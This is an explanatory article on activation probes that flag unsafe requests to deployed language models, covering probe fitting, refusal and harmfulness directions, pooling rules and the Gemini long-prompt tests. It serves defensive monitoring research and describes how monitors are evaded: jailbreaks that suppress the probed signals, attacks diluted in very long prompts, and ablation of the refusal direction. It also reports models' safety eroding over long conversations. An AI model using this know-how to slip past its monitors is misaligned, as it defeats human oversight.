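# Activation-based monitors for detecting unsafe requests to deployed language models

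## What an activation monitor is and what it watches for

An activation-based monitor is a safety system that runs alongside a deployed language model. While the model handles a request, the monitor takes some of the internal numbers the model computes, combines them into a score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator decides how to respond to an alarm, for example by running a second check with a slower system or blocking the answer.

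### Activations and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector using the tokens before it. By the middle of the stack, the vector for "shoot" in a question about wedding photography differs from the vector for "shoot" in a threat. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

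An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer (many papers call it a hidden state). Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a request of 500 tokens produces 40,000 activations, each several thousand numbers long. A monitor can work with a small share of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used only layer 31 of that model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also used a single layer, from the middle of Google's model, which leaves one activation per token.

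The monitor scores an activation by taking its dot product with a direction. A direction is a fixed vector with as many numbers as the activation, which engineers learn in advance from labelled examples so that harmful and benign requests differ along it. To compute the dot product, the monitor multiplies each number in the activation by the number in the same position in the direction, then adds up the results. The total is called the projection of the activation onto the direction.

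Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold 1.5. A request arrives whose activation is (2, 1, 5). Its score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0

and the monitor raises an alarm. A benign request follows, with the activation (0.5, 1, 5). Its score is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.1, and there is no alarm. The 5 is the largest number in both activations, yet it makes no difference to either score, because the direction has a zero in that place.

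The score usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a projection plus a constant. With a constant of −1.5, the two requests above score 0.5 and −0.4, and the alarm now goes off for scores above zero. Many probes then use a sigmoid function to map the score to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 0.62 and 0.40 here. Neither the constant nor the sigmoid changes which request scores higher. The final score may not be a reliable probability. McKenzie and colleagues found their probe too poorly calibrated to treat 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt.

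### Why monitor a model that already refuses

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and for plainly worded requests the training mostly works. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to three open models and got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When they added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, the rate rose to 65.3% to 88.5%. Kramár and colleagues build monitors because, they say, current training techniques are not robust enough to be the only defence.

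A separate safeguard can stop many jailbreaks that the model itself would let through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with classifiers checking the text going in and out. Those classifiers were themselves language models, and they increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A separate safeguard also has an advantage over more refusal training, because engineers can patch it without retraining the main model and risking side effects elsewhere.

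Monitoring activations keeps the extra safeguard while avoiding most of the added computation. The monitored model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds only the dot product. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated the computation for a probe that covers all layers of a mid-sized model, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. One multiplication and one addition per number makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues note that a separate monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the running cost. Only whoever runs the model can make this saving, because nobody else has the activations.

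Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they take little compute. An activation is a fixed function of the text the model has received, so it cannot contain anything about the request that the text lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally that an observer free to analyse the full text in any way would do at least as well with the text as with the activations. Activations provide the same information in a more usable form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of the image file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who needs to run away. In practice, activation monitors and text monitors also make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores on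 jailbreak attempts agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.

### From research instrument to safeguard

Alain and Bengio devised linear probes to study image-recognition networks. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer and found that deeper layers separated the categories better. They compared their probes to thermometers and made sure that taking measurements did not affect the network. From 2023 onwards, researchers applied the method to safety. McKenzie and colleagues list earlier probes for hazardous information (2023), truthfulness (2024) and deception (2025), and added their own. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes as jailbreak detectors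 at Anthropic, but not yet against people trying to defeat them. Deployment followed in 2026. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running on Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced activation classifiers for two of its models, Sol and Terra.

### Single requests and safety erosion

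Most of these monitors look for a single harmful request, and the labels in their training data determine what counts as harmful. Kramár and colleagues targeted requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems make very similar requests. Anthropic's probes target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on "high-stakes" exchanges, a broader category that includes ordinary questions about medicine or investments. A high score from that probe means that a mistake could have serious consequences, but it isn't evidence of bad intent.

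Safety erosion is a different target. It is a gradual loss of the model's safe behaviour, for example during a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT. In long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.

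Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons, and had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pressing for an answer. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe. By the eleventh message after the opening request, the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 101st it was 15% to 44%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study used only two requests and one automatic classifier as judge, but the decline appeared for every model and both requests.

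Models can also start giving unsafe answers within a few turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. The rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

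In Salmani and Lewis's data, the classifier labeled more of the simulated user's messages as safe as the conversations went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. A monitor that scored each user message in isolation might therefore raise fewer alarms as the danger grew. Salmani and Lewis point out that some of those messages may have pursued the harmful aim indirectly, but a monitor can detect this only from the conversation as a whole.

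Erosion can also begin without an attacker. Lu and colleagues built a direction that separates a model's default assistant manner from other characters it can play, then tracked the projection of the model's activations onto it at each turn of simulated conversations. Low values are the worrying ones. The projection stayed in its normal range during coding and writing help but fell in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even without a jailbreak. In a separate test that opened with requests to play a role, the projection at the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The projection is therefore worth tracking, but a low value is not enough reason to cut off a user.

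It is less clear whether the damage accumulates. Salmani and Lewis think their results fit a process in which earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make later ones more likely. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message largely predicted the projection's value but predicted little of its change from the previous turn. The two teams measured different things, so both may be right.

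### Measuring a monitor

Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and a table of counts is the easiest way to see them. Suppose a monitor handles 100 harmful and 10,000 benign requests:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 43 out of 100, or 43%. The other 57 are misses, and their share is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. A monitor's operating point is its FPR and TPR at the threshold it actually uses. The counts are invented, but McKenzie and colleagues reported these rates for their best probe. The best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55% of harmful cases at the same FPR.

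Changing the threshold changes the operating point. In the worked example, lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 would have raised an alarm on the benign request as well. Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful requests score 2.0 and 1.2, and three benign ones score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.3, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

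The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show how well a monitor performs at a particular threshold. Adding 10 to all five scores would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but with the threshold still at 1.5, every request would now raise an alarm. Gao found the opposite problem in a monitor that reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its chosen threshold.

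### The working parts

The first part of a working monitor is the direction, which gives every token in a request a score. A pooling rule then reduces those hundreds or thousands of scores to one. The threshold determines which requests raise an alarm, and so how many benign users are flagged for each harmful request caught. To detect safety erosion, the operator also needs to track scores over time, for instance with a control chart, a method from factory quality control that compares a statistic with limits based on normal behaviour. The last part is the response, which is everything the system does after an alarm.

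Finally, a monitor needs upkeep. Companies compress and fine-tune their models after release, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, while the probe stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that even benign updates can shift the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC barely changes.

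## How the direction is learned

To learn a direction, engineers run labelled harmful and benign requests through the monitored model, record the activations, choose a layer, and fit a vector to the labels. Because the vector is fitted to these examples, a flaw in them affects every score the monitor produces.

### From labelled requests to activations

Many teams take their examples from public collections. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat. Collections assembled for different purposes tend to differ in style as well as in harm, and a fitting method will use any difference that predicts the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured this problem in publicly available safety datasets. On the 14 datasets where the check could be run, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs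 reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which two examples share all their text except the words that decide the label. One request asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless version asks about "stage money notes" instead. Tone and topic hardly differ within a pair, so they are of little use for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Each dataset has up to a million labelled examples.

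The labels can also come from another model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to give each exchange a graded score, then trained their probe to match those scores. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

Next, the engineers decide which activations to record. Some probes score every token and pool the results. The simplest use only the last token of the prompt, whose activation can draw on all the text before it. In a chat, the software wraps each message in a template that adds a few marker tokens between the message and the model's reply, so the last token of the prompt comes from the template rather than the user. The choice between recording this token and recording the last token of the user's message matters a great deal.

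### Three ways to fit the vector

The simplest method is the difference of means. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the harmful requests and μ₀ the average of the benign ones. The direction is

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers often rescale d to length 1, which leaves the ranking of requests unchanged. The method has nothing to tune and gives usable results with a few hundred examples.

Logistic regression searches for the vector w and constant b that best predict the labels. For an activation h, the predicted probability of harm is

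p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and the method minimises

−∑ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over all examples and y is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. The second term penalises long vectors. Without it, a few hundred examples described by several thousand numbers each would leave many vectors that separate the training set perfectly, some of them by accident. Wu and Wei tried eight penalty strengths for each probe and chose among them.

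A third method starts from the difference of means and corrects it with the covariance matrix C, which records how much each pair of numbers in the activation varies together among requests with the same label:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A two-dimensional example shows why the correction matters. Suppose benign activations average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 1). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the formality of the text. The difference of means is (2, 1). The inverse of C is 1/0.36 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), so the corrected vector is (3.33, −1.67), which points the same way as (2, −1). The second number now has a negative weight, although it is higher on average for harmful requests, because it is more useful for estimating the noise the two numbers share. Subtracting it removes much of that noise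 from the first number.

The two directions can rank the same pair of requests differently:

| | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Benign request | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.89 in this example and the corrected vector has an AUROC of 0.94. The gap is wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, where the difference of means detects 28% of harmful requests and the corrected vector detects 46%. When the numbers are uncorrelated and equally noisy, C changes only the length of the vector, so both methods give the same direction.

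Logistic regression falls between the two. It converges on the corrected vector when the noise is normal, both groups have the same covariance and there is plenty of data, but it points along the difference of means when the penalty is very strong. The full correction is hard to estimate from little data. For activations of 3,584 numbers, C has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and 600 prompts are too few to determine them. The matrix has no inverse until the engineers stabilise it, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal. This is a good reason to keep using the difference of means when labels are scarce.

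### Refusal and harmfulness

All three methods find a vector that separates the labels, but they don't establish what the vector represents. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed in several chat models as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). When they removed this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions.

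Researchers have measured the direction on the template tokens that follow the user's message. *COSMIC* (2025) computes a candidate direction at every layer for each of the last five of these tokens, then selects one candidate.

Models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction learned from those requests could track either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations for accepted harmful instructions lay closer to those for other harmful instructions at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to those for accepted harmless instructions at the last token of the template. The same examples and formula can therefore give a harmfulness direction at one token and a refusal direction a few tokens later.

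Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions also have different effects. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and permitted only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

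A reader of the team's LessWrong post objected that a real refusal means declining to answer, so a "No" here might show that the refusal direction had failed to produce one. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name is mainly functional, and that the direction seems to elicit words of refusal rather than a considered decision to decline. The objection affects the meaning of "refusal" more than the separation between the two directions, since only the harmfulness direction reversed the answer.

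The difference matters for monitoring because a jailbreak succeeds when the model does not refuse. A monitor that projects onto the refusal direction can therefore miss exactly the requests it was built to catch, while one that projects onto harmfulness may still flag them. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal. On one family of successful jailbreaks against the Qwen2 model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so these figures are true-positive rates, and comparing the two as monitors also requires their false-positive rates.

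Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction is not a dependable fallback. They projected the prompts of three published jailbreaks onto both directions in Llama-3.1-8B. One jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and the third suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like benign ones. The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, it was strong for two of the jailbreaks and moderate for the one that had suppressed both signals. A monitor that also covers the reply may therefore detect a jailbreak it missed in the prompt, but only after the model has begun to produce the harmful text.

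The harmfulness direction can reflect punctuation as well as harm, because researchers measure it at the last token of the instruction, which is often a punctuation mark. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found the harmfulness pattern only at that token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction there for 75 pretraining runs, and in 71 of them the identity of the final token explained the projections. If the harmful examples more often end in a full stop and the benign ones in a question mark, the difference of means will include that difference in punctuation. Engineers can balance the endings in the training set, or subtract the average projection for each ending before interpreting the rest.

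A single vector may also be too simple a description. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effect on the model's output instead of by averaging activations. They found several independent directions, and also cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all sums of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to a missing capability or an unclear request. So a refusal monitor might also react when a model turns down a harmless task it cannot do.

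Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. A monitor trained on requests about cybercrime may therefore work poorly on requests about weapons. This is a reason to train on every category the operator cares about, or to fit a separate probe to each.

### Choosing the layers

Early layers contain little that a probe can use. Wu and Wei fitted a last-token probe to every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to tell true statements from false ones. At the first layer, the probe's error (1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing) was 0.40 to 0.48. The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through each model, and its error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's.

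The same range looks sensible for separating harmfulness from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart from about layer 20 to layer 28. It would be difficult to detect one without the other using a probe at layer 12. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that the two directions became active together, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67, which suggests that jailbreaks partly exploit the gap between them.

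The best layer varies from model to model, so engineers usually choose it using held-out examples. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) scored layers by whether a second set of prompts gives nearly the same direction, whether the two groups' averages classify new prompts correctly, and how far safe prompts lie on the safe side of the boundary. These checks need only text and some neutral images. They used them to choose where to intervene in the model, but the same checks would suit a monitor.

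An engineer can also use every layer instead of choosing among them. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and fitted a single linear probe to it. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every version of the probe that used fewer layers did worse.

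Using every layer adds many more weights to learn. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei's last-token probe has 3,584 weights and their all-layer probe has 100,352. With only 32 labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 lower. It first became higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, it was 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. The all-layer probe also scores every token, so these differences can't be attributed to the extra layers alone. The test on Claude is better evidence on whether extra layers help, although it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

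A probe that reads only one layer can still perform well. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained four probes to detect harmful replies from layer 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, they report AUROCs from 0.965 to 0.982 for these probes. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset reached 0.995 but took much more compute to run.

### How much data, and how large a model

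Before *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a team could only find out how many labels it needed by training probes and looking. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels, and fitted formulas to the results. The first formula gives the lowest error that a model of N billion parameters allows, however many labels the team collects:

E(N) = A × N^−α

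For telling true from false statements with an all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the size of the model therefore multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here B is about 3,400. With no labels the error is 0.5, and it falls towards the floor E(N) as the number of labels D grows. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters the floor is about 0.096. With 10,000 labels the fraction on the right is 0.11, which adds 0.044 to the floor and gives an error of 0.14.

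The formula is useful for planning but can be well off for a particular model. It predicts that the same model needs about 8,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, but in measurements the model needed 16,000. The formulas did better on models left out of the fit. When fitted on smaller models, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

How many labels a probe needs depends heavily on the task. Wu and Wei's measurements for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 show the range:

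| Task and target AUROC | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, 0.90 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Harmful request, 0.95 | not reached | 19,000 | 790 |
| Harmful request hidden in a document, 0.90 | not reached | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak, 0.90 | not reached | not reached | 20,000 |

Operators rarely choose a model for the sake of its monitor, so the floor is the most useful part of the result, because they can use it to judge when further labelling would waste money. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that adding more didn't help.

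The formulas describe base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, whereas operators monitor the finished assistants. This difference seems to favour the operator, since the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had between 0.60 and 0.87 times the error of the base models on the true-or-false task at 100,000 labels. Wu and Wei also refitted the formulas to the share of harmful cases missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fit was about as good.

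Adding more labels of the same kind does not make up for a lack of variety, but adding variety can increase false positives. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a harm probe with an AUROC of 0.996 on plain prompts. It detected 97% of harmful prompts phrased like its training data, but only 49% of those phrased differently. Training on a mixture of harmful sources raised the detection rate, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmful-sounding benign prompts from 12% to 64%. Varied harmful examples therefore probably need equally varied benign examples that closely resemble them.

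Images cause a related problem. D'Incà and colleagues took refusal directions learned from text and projected images onto them. Safe and unsafe images both scored high, because images as a whole lie towards the refusal side. When they subtracted the average activation of randomly coloured images, their angle-based measure separated the two groups much better. In a monitor that uses a plain dot product, the subtraction would lower every image's score by the same amount, which would have the same effect as a separate threshold for images.

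### Larger classifiers and sparse autoencoders

Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with a small neural network on the same layer, which is more flexible and might find patterns that a linear probe misses. With a million labels, the average AUROC over 13 models fell by 0.001 to 0.004, depending on the size of the network.

Another candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to show why its 11 refusal directions differ yet have similar effects. The directions share a core of features, and each kind of refusal adds some of its own, which shape the style of the answer.

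This explains how refusal works inside the model, but it doesn't show that a monitor built on such features catches more harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues mention classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features as related work, but fit their own probe to ordinary activations. If a neural network trained on a million labels detects nothing that a linear probe misses, rewriting the same activations as features is unlikely to improve detection much either. The features could still help engineers see what a probe has learned, such as whether it relies on the punctuation at the end of a prompt.

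## Turning token scores into one score for a request

The pooling rule, which combines a request's token scores into a single score, can determine whether a monitor works on long documents. In a test on Gemini, one probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. Another probe, also trained only on short examples but with a different pooling rule, missed 3%.

### The pooling rules

In the formulas below, sⱼ is the score of token j, n is the number of tokens and S is the pooled score. The last-token rule keeps only the final score:

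S = sₙ

This rule works only when the model has carried the relevant information forward to the last token.

The mean gives every token the same weight:

S = (1/n) ∑ sⱼ

Averaging the token scores over a long text limits the effect of one odd token, but it also limits the effect of a short harmful passage, so the monitor can miss it. Taking the maximum, S = max sⱼ, makes the monitor more likely to catch such a passage, but a single odd token with a high score is then enough to raise a false alarm.

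Other rules smooth the scores first and take the maximum afterwards. The maximum of rolling means averages every run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

S = maxₜ (1/k)(sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. An exponential moving average (EMA) instead updates a running value m at each token, and the rule keeps the highest value that m reaches:

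mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0

S = maxⱼ mⱼ

With α = 0.5, the newest token counts for half of the moving average, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Engineers train an ordinary mean probe and apply the moving average only when the monitor runs.

Attention pooling is a weighted mean in which the weights depend on the activations. A second learned vector, q, gives each token an attention score aⱼ = q·hⱼ, where hⱼ is the token's activation:

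S = ∑ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / ∑ exp(aⱼ)

Tokens with high attention scores dominate the result, so irrelevant text can have little effect on it. Softmax pooling is a simpler version that computes the weights from the scores sⱼ themselves. An attention probe can also have several heads, each with its own pair of vectors, and add the heads' results together.

Kramár and colleagues developed two further rules for Gemini. In both, a small neural network transforms each activation before the probe scores it. MultiMax replaces the weighted mean with a maximum, so each head h contributes its own highest-scoring token:

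S = ∑ₕ maxⱼ sⱼ,ₕ

Their other rule combines attention with rolling means. It computes the attention-weighted mean inside every window of ten tokens, then takes the maximum over all windows:

S = maxₜ [∑ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / ∑ exp(aⱼ)], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

### A short harmful passage in a long text

An invented example shows what these rules do as a text grows. Suppose the scores of benign tokens average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and vary independently. Someone hides a harmful passage of 20 tokens, whose scores average 3, in an otherwise benign text. The table gives the typical pooled score with and without the passage:

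| Rule | 1,000 tokens, benign | 1,000 tokens, with passage | 1 million tokens, benign | 1 million tokens, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Maximum | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Maximum of rolling means (10 tokens) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The passage adds 20 × 3 = 60 to the sum of the scores, which raises the mean over a million tokens by 0.00006. The mean varies by chance by about 0.001 between benign texts, so no threshold could separate texts containing the passage from benign ones.

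The maximum easily catches the passage in the shorter text, but it also picks up benign tokens that score high by chance. About one benign token in 32,000 scores above 4, so with the threshold at 4, about 3% of benign 1,000-token texts would raise a false alarm. A benign text of a million tokens would almost certainly raise a false alarm, because it contains about 32 such tokens. Raising the threshold for longer texts would not help much, because the highest-scoring benign token in a million typically scores as high as the highest-scoring token in the harmful passage.

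Averaging over ten tokens removes most of the spikes, since ten neighbouring tokens rarely all score high by chance. A threshold of 2.5 would now separate benign from harmful texts at both lengths. The EMA with α = 0.5 smooths less, reducing independent noise only as much as a three-token average would.

Attention pooling can pick out the passage too, but the weights it needs depend on the length of the text. For the 20 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight, each must weigh 49 times as much as a benign token in the shorter text and about 50,000 times as much in the longer one. These ratios correspond to attention score gaps of 3.9 and 10.8. Training on short texts does little to teach the probe the larger gap.

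In real requests, neighbouring tokens share a topic, so a benign paragraph about malware can raise the scores of dozens of tokens in a row, and a window of ten tokens does not cancel this.

### The Gemini experiment

Kramár and colleagues encountered the same problem with real prompts. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples of attacks and harmless prompts, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on very long prompts. They made the harmless ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, by adding public code repositories before or after users' coding requests. For the attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

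They set each threshold on separate validation prompts, all of them short, with a weighting that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most. The results on long prompts were:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False positives on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, EMA with maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
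| Maximum of rolling attention means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The results match the invented example. The mean and attention probes dilute the attack. The two rules that take the maximum of single-token or lightly smoothed scores catch nearly every attack but flag many harmless prompts. Rolling attention keeps both error rates low, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. They write that the attention probe triggers too often on long prompts, but in their results it has no false positives and misses most attacks.

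The mean linear probe was probably weaker than it needed to be. On a set of public classification tasks, linear probes trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for larger probes. But poor training cannot fully explain the failure on long prompts, because the attention probe did well on the public tasks and still missed 88% of the long attacks.

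Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Kramár and colleagues had 436 long attacks left after removing prompts that overlapped with the training data, so a difference of two percentage points is fewer than ten prompts. No rule was best in every setting. In conversations that turned malicious over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks and the EMA probe missed only 5%, but the EMA probe flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations built to resemble the malicious ones.

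The alternative is to train on long texts. The table shows that this works for attention pooling, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for texts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the engineers had to build a system to move activations in and out during training. Operators who retrain their probes often would pay that cost each time.

Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for a better rule. They gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. Early in the run, it produced a version of MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, although it had not been given MultiMax. The final design keeps both the highest and the lowest value from each head.

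AlphaEvolve's final design missed 4.76% of long attacks, with 1.72% false positives. Its weighted error over all the tests was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe it started from and 2.64% for the selected probe. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. The search also had the advantage of using long texts to compare candidate designs, although it did not train the probes on them.

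A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers that training starts from, so some of the apparent progress during the search came from picking designs that had lucky starts. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their own probes from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data, which typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points. Moving from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, so a team with limited time should work on the design first.

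### Shorter texts

Taking a maximum is less useful when texts are short or the evidence is spread out. McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate probe with each rule to recognise high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and the last-token rule did consistently badly. The two maximum rules came close to the others only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in those dialogues may depend on specific words, whereas elsewhere they often depend on the whole conversation. Attention pooling also did best on the public classification tasks in the Gemini study, with AlphaEvolve's designs close behind. Those tasks drew their training and test texts from the same source, so they did not test how the probes handle a change in length.

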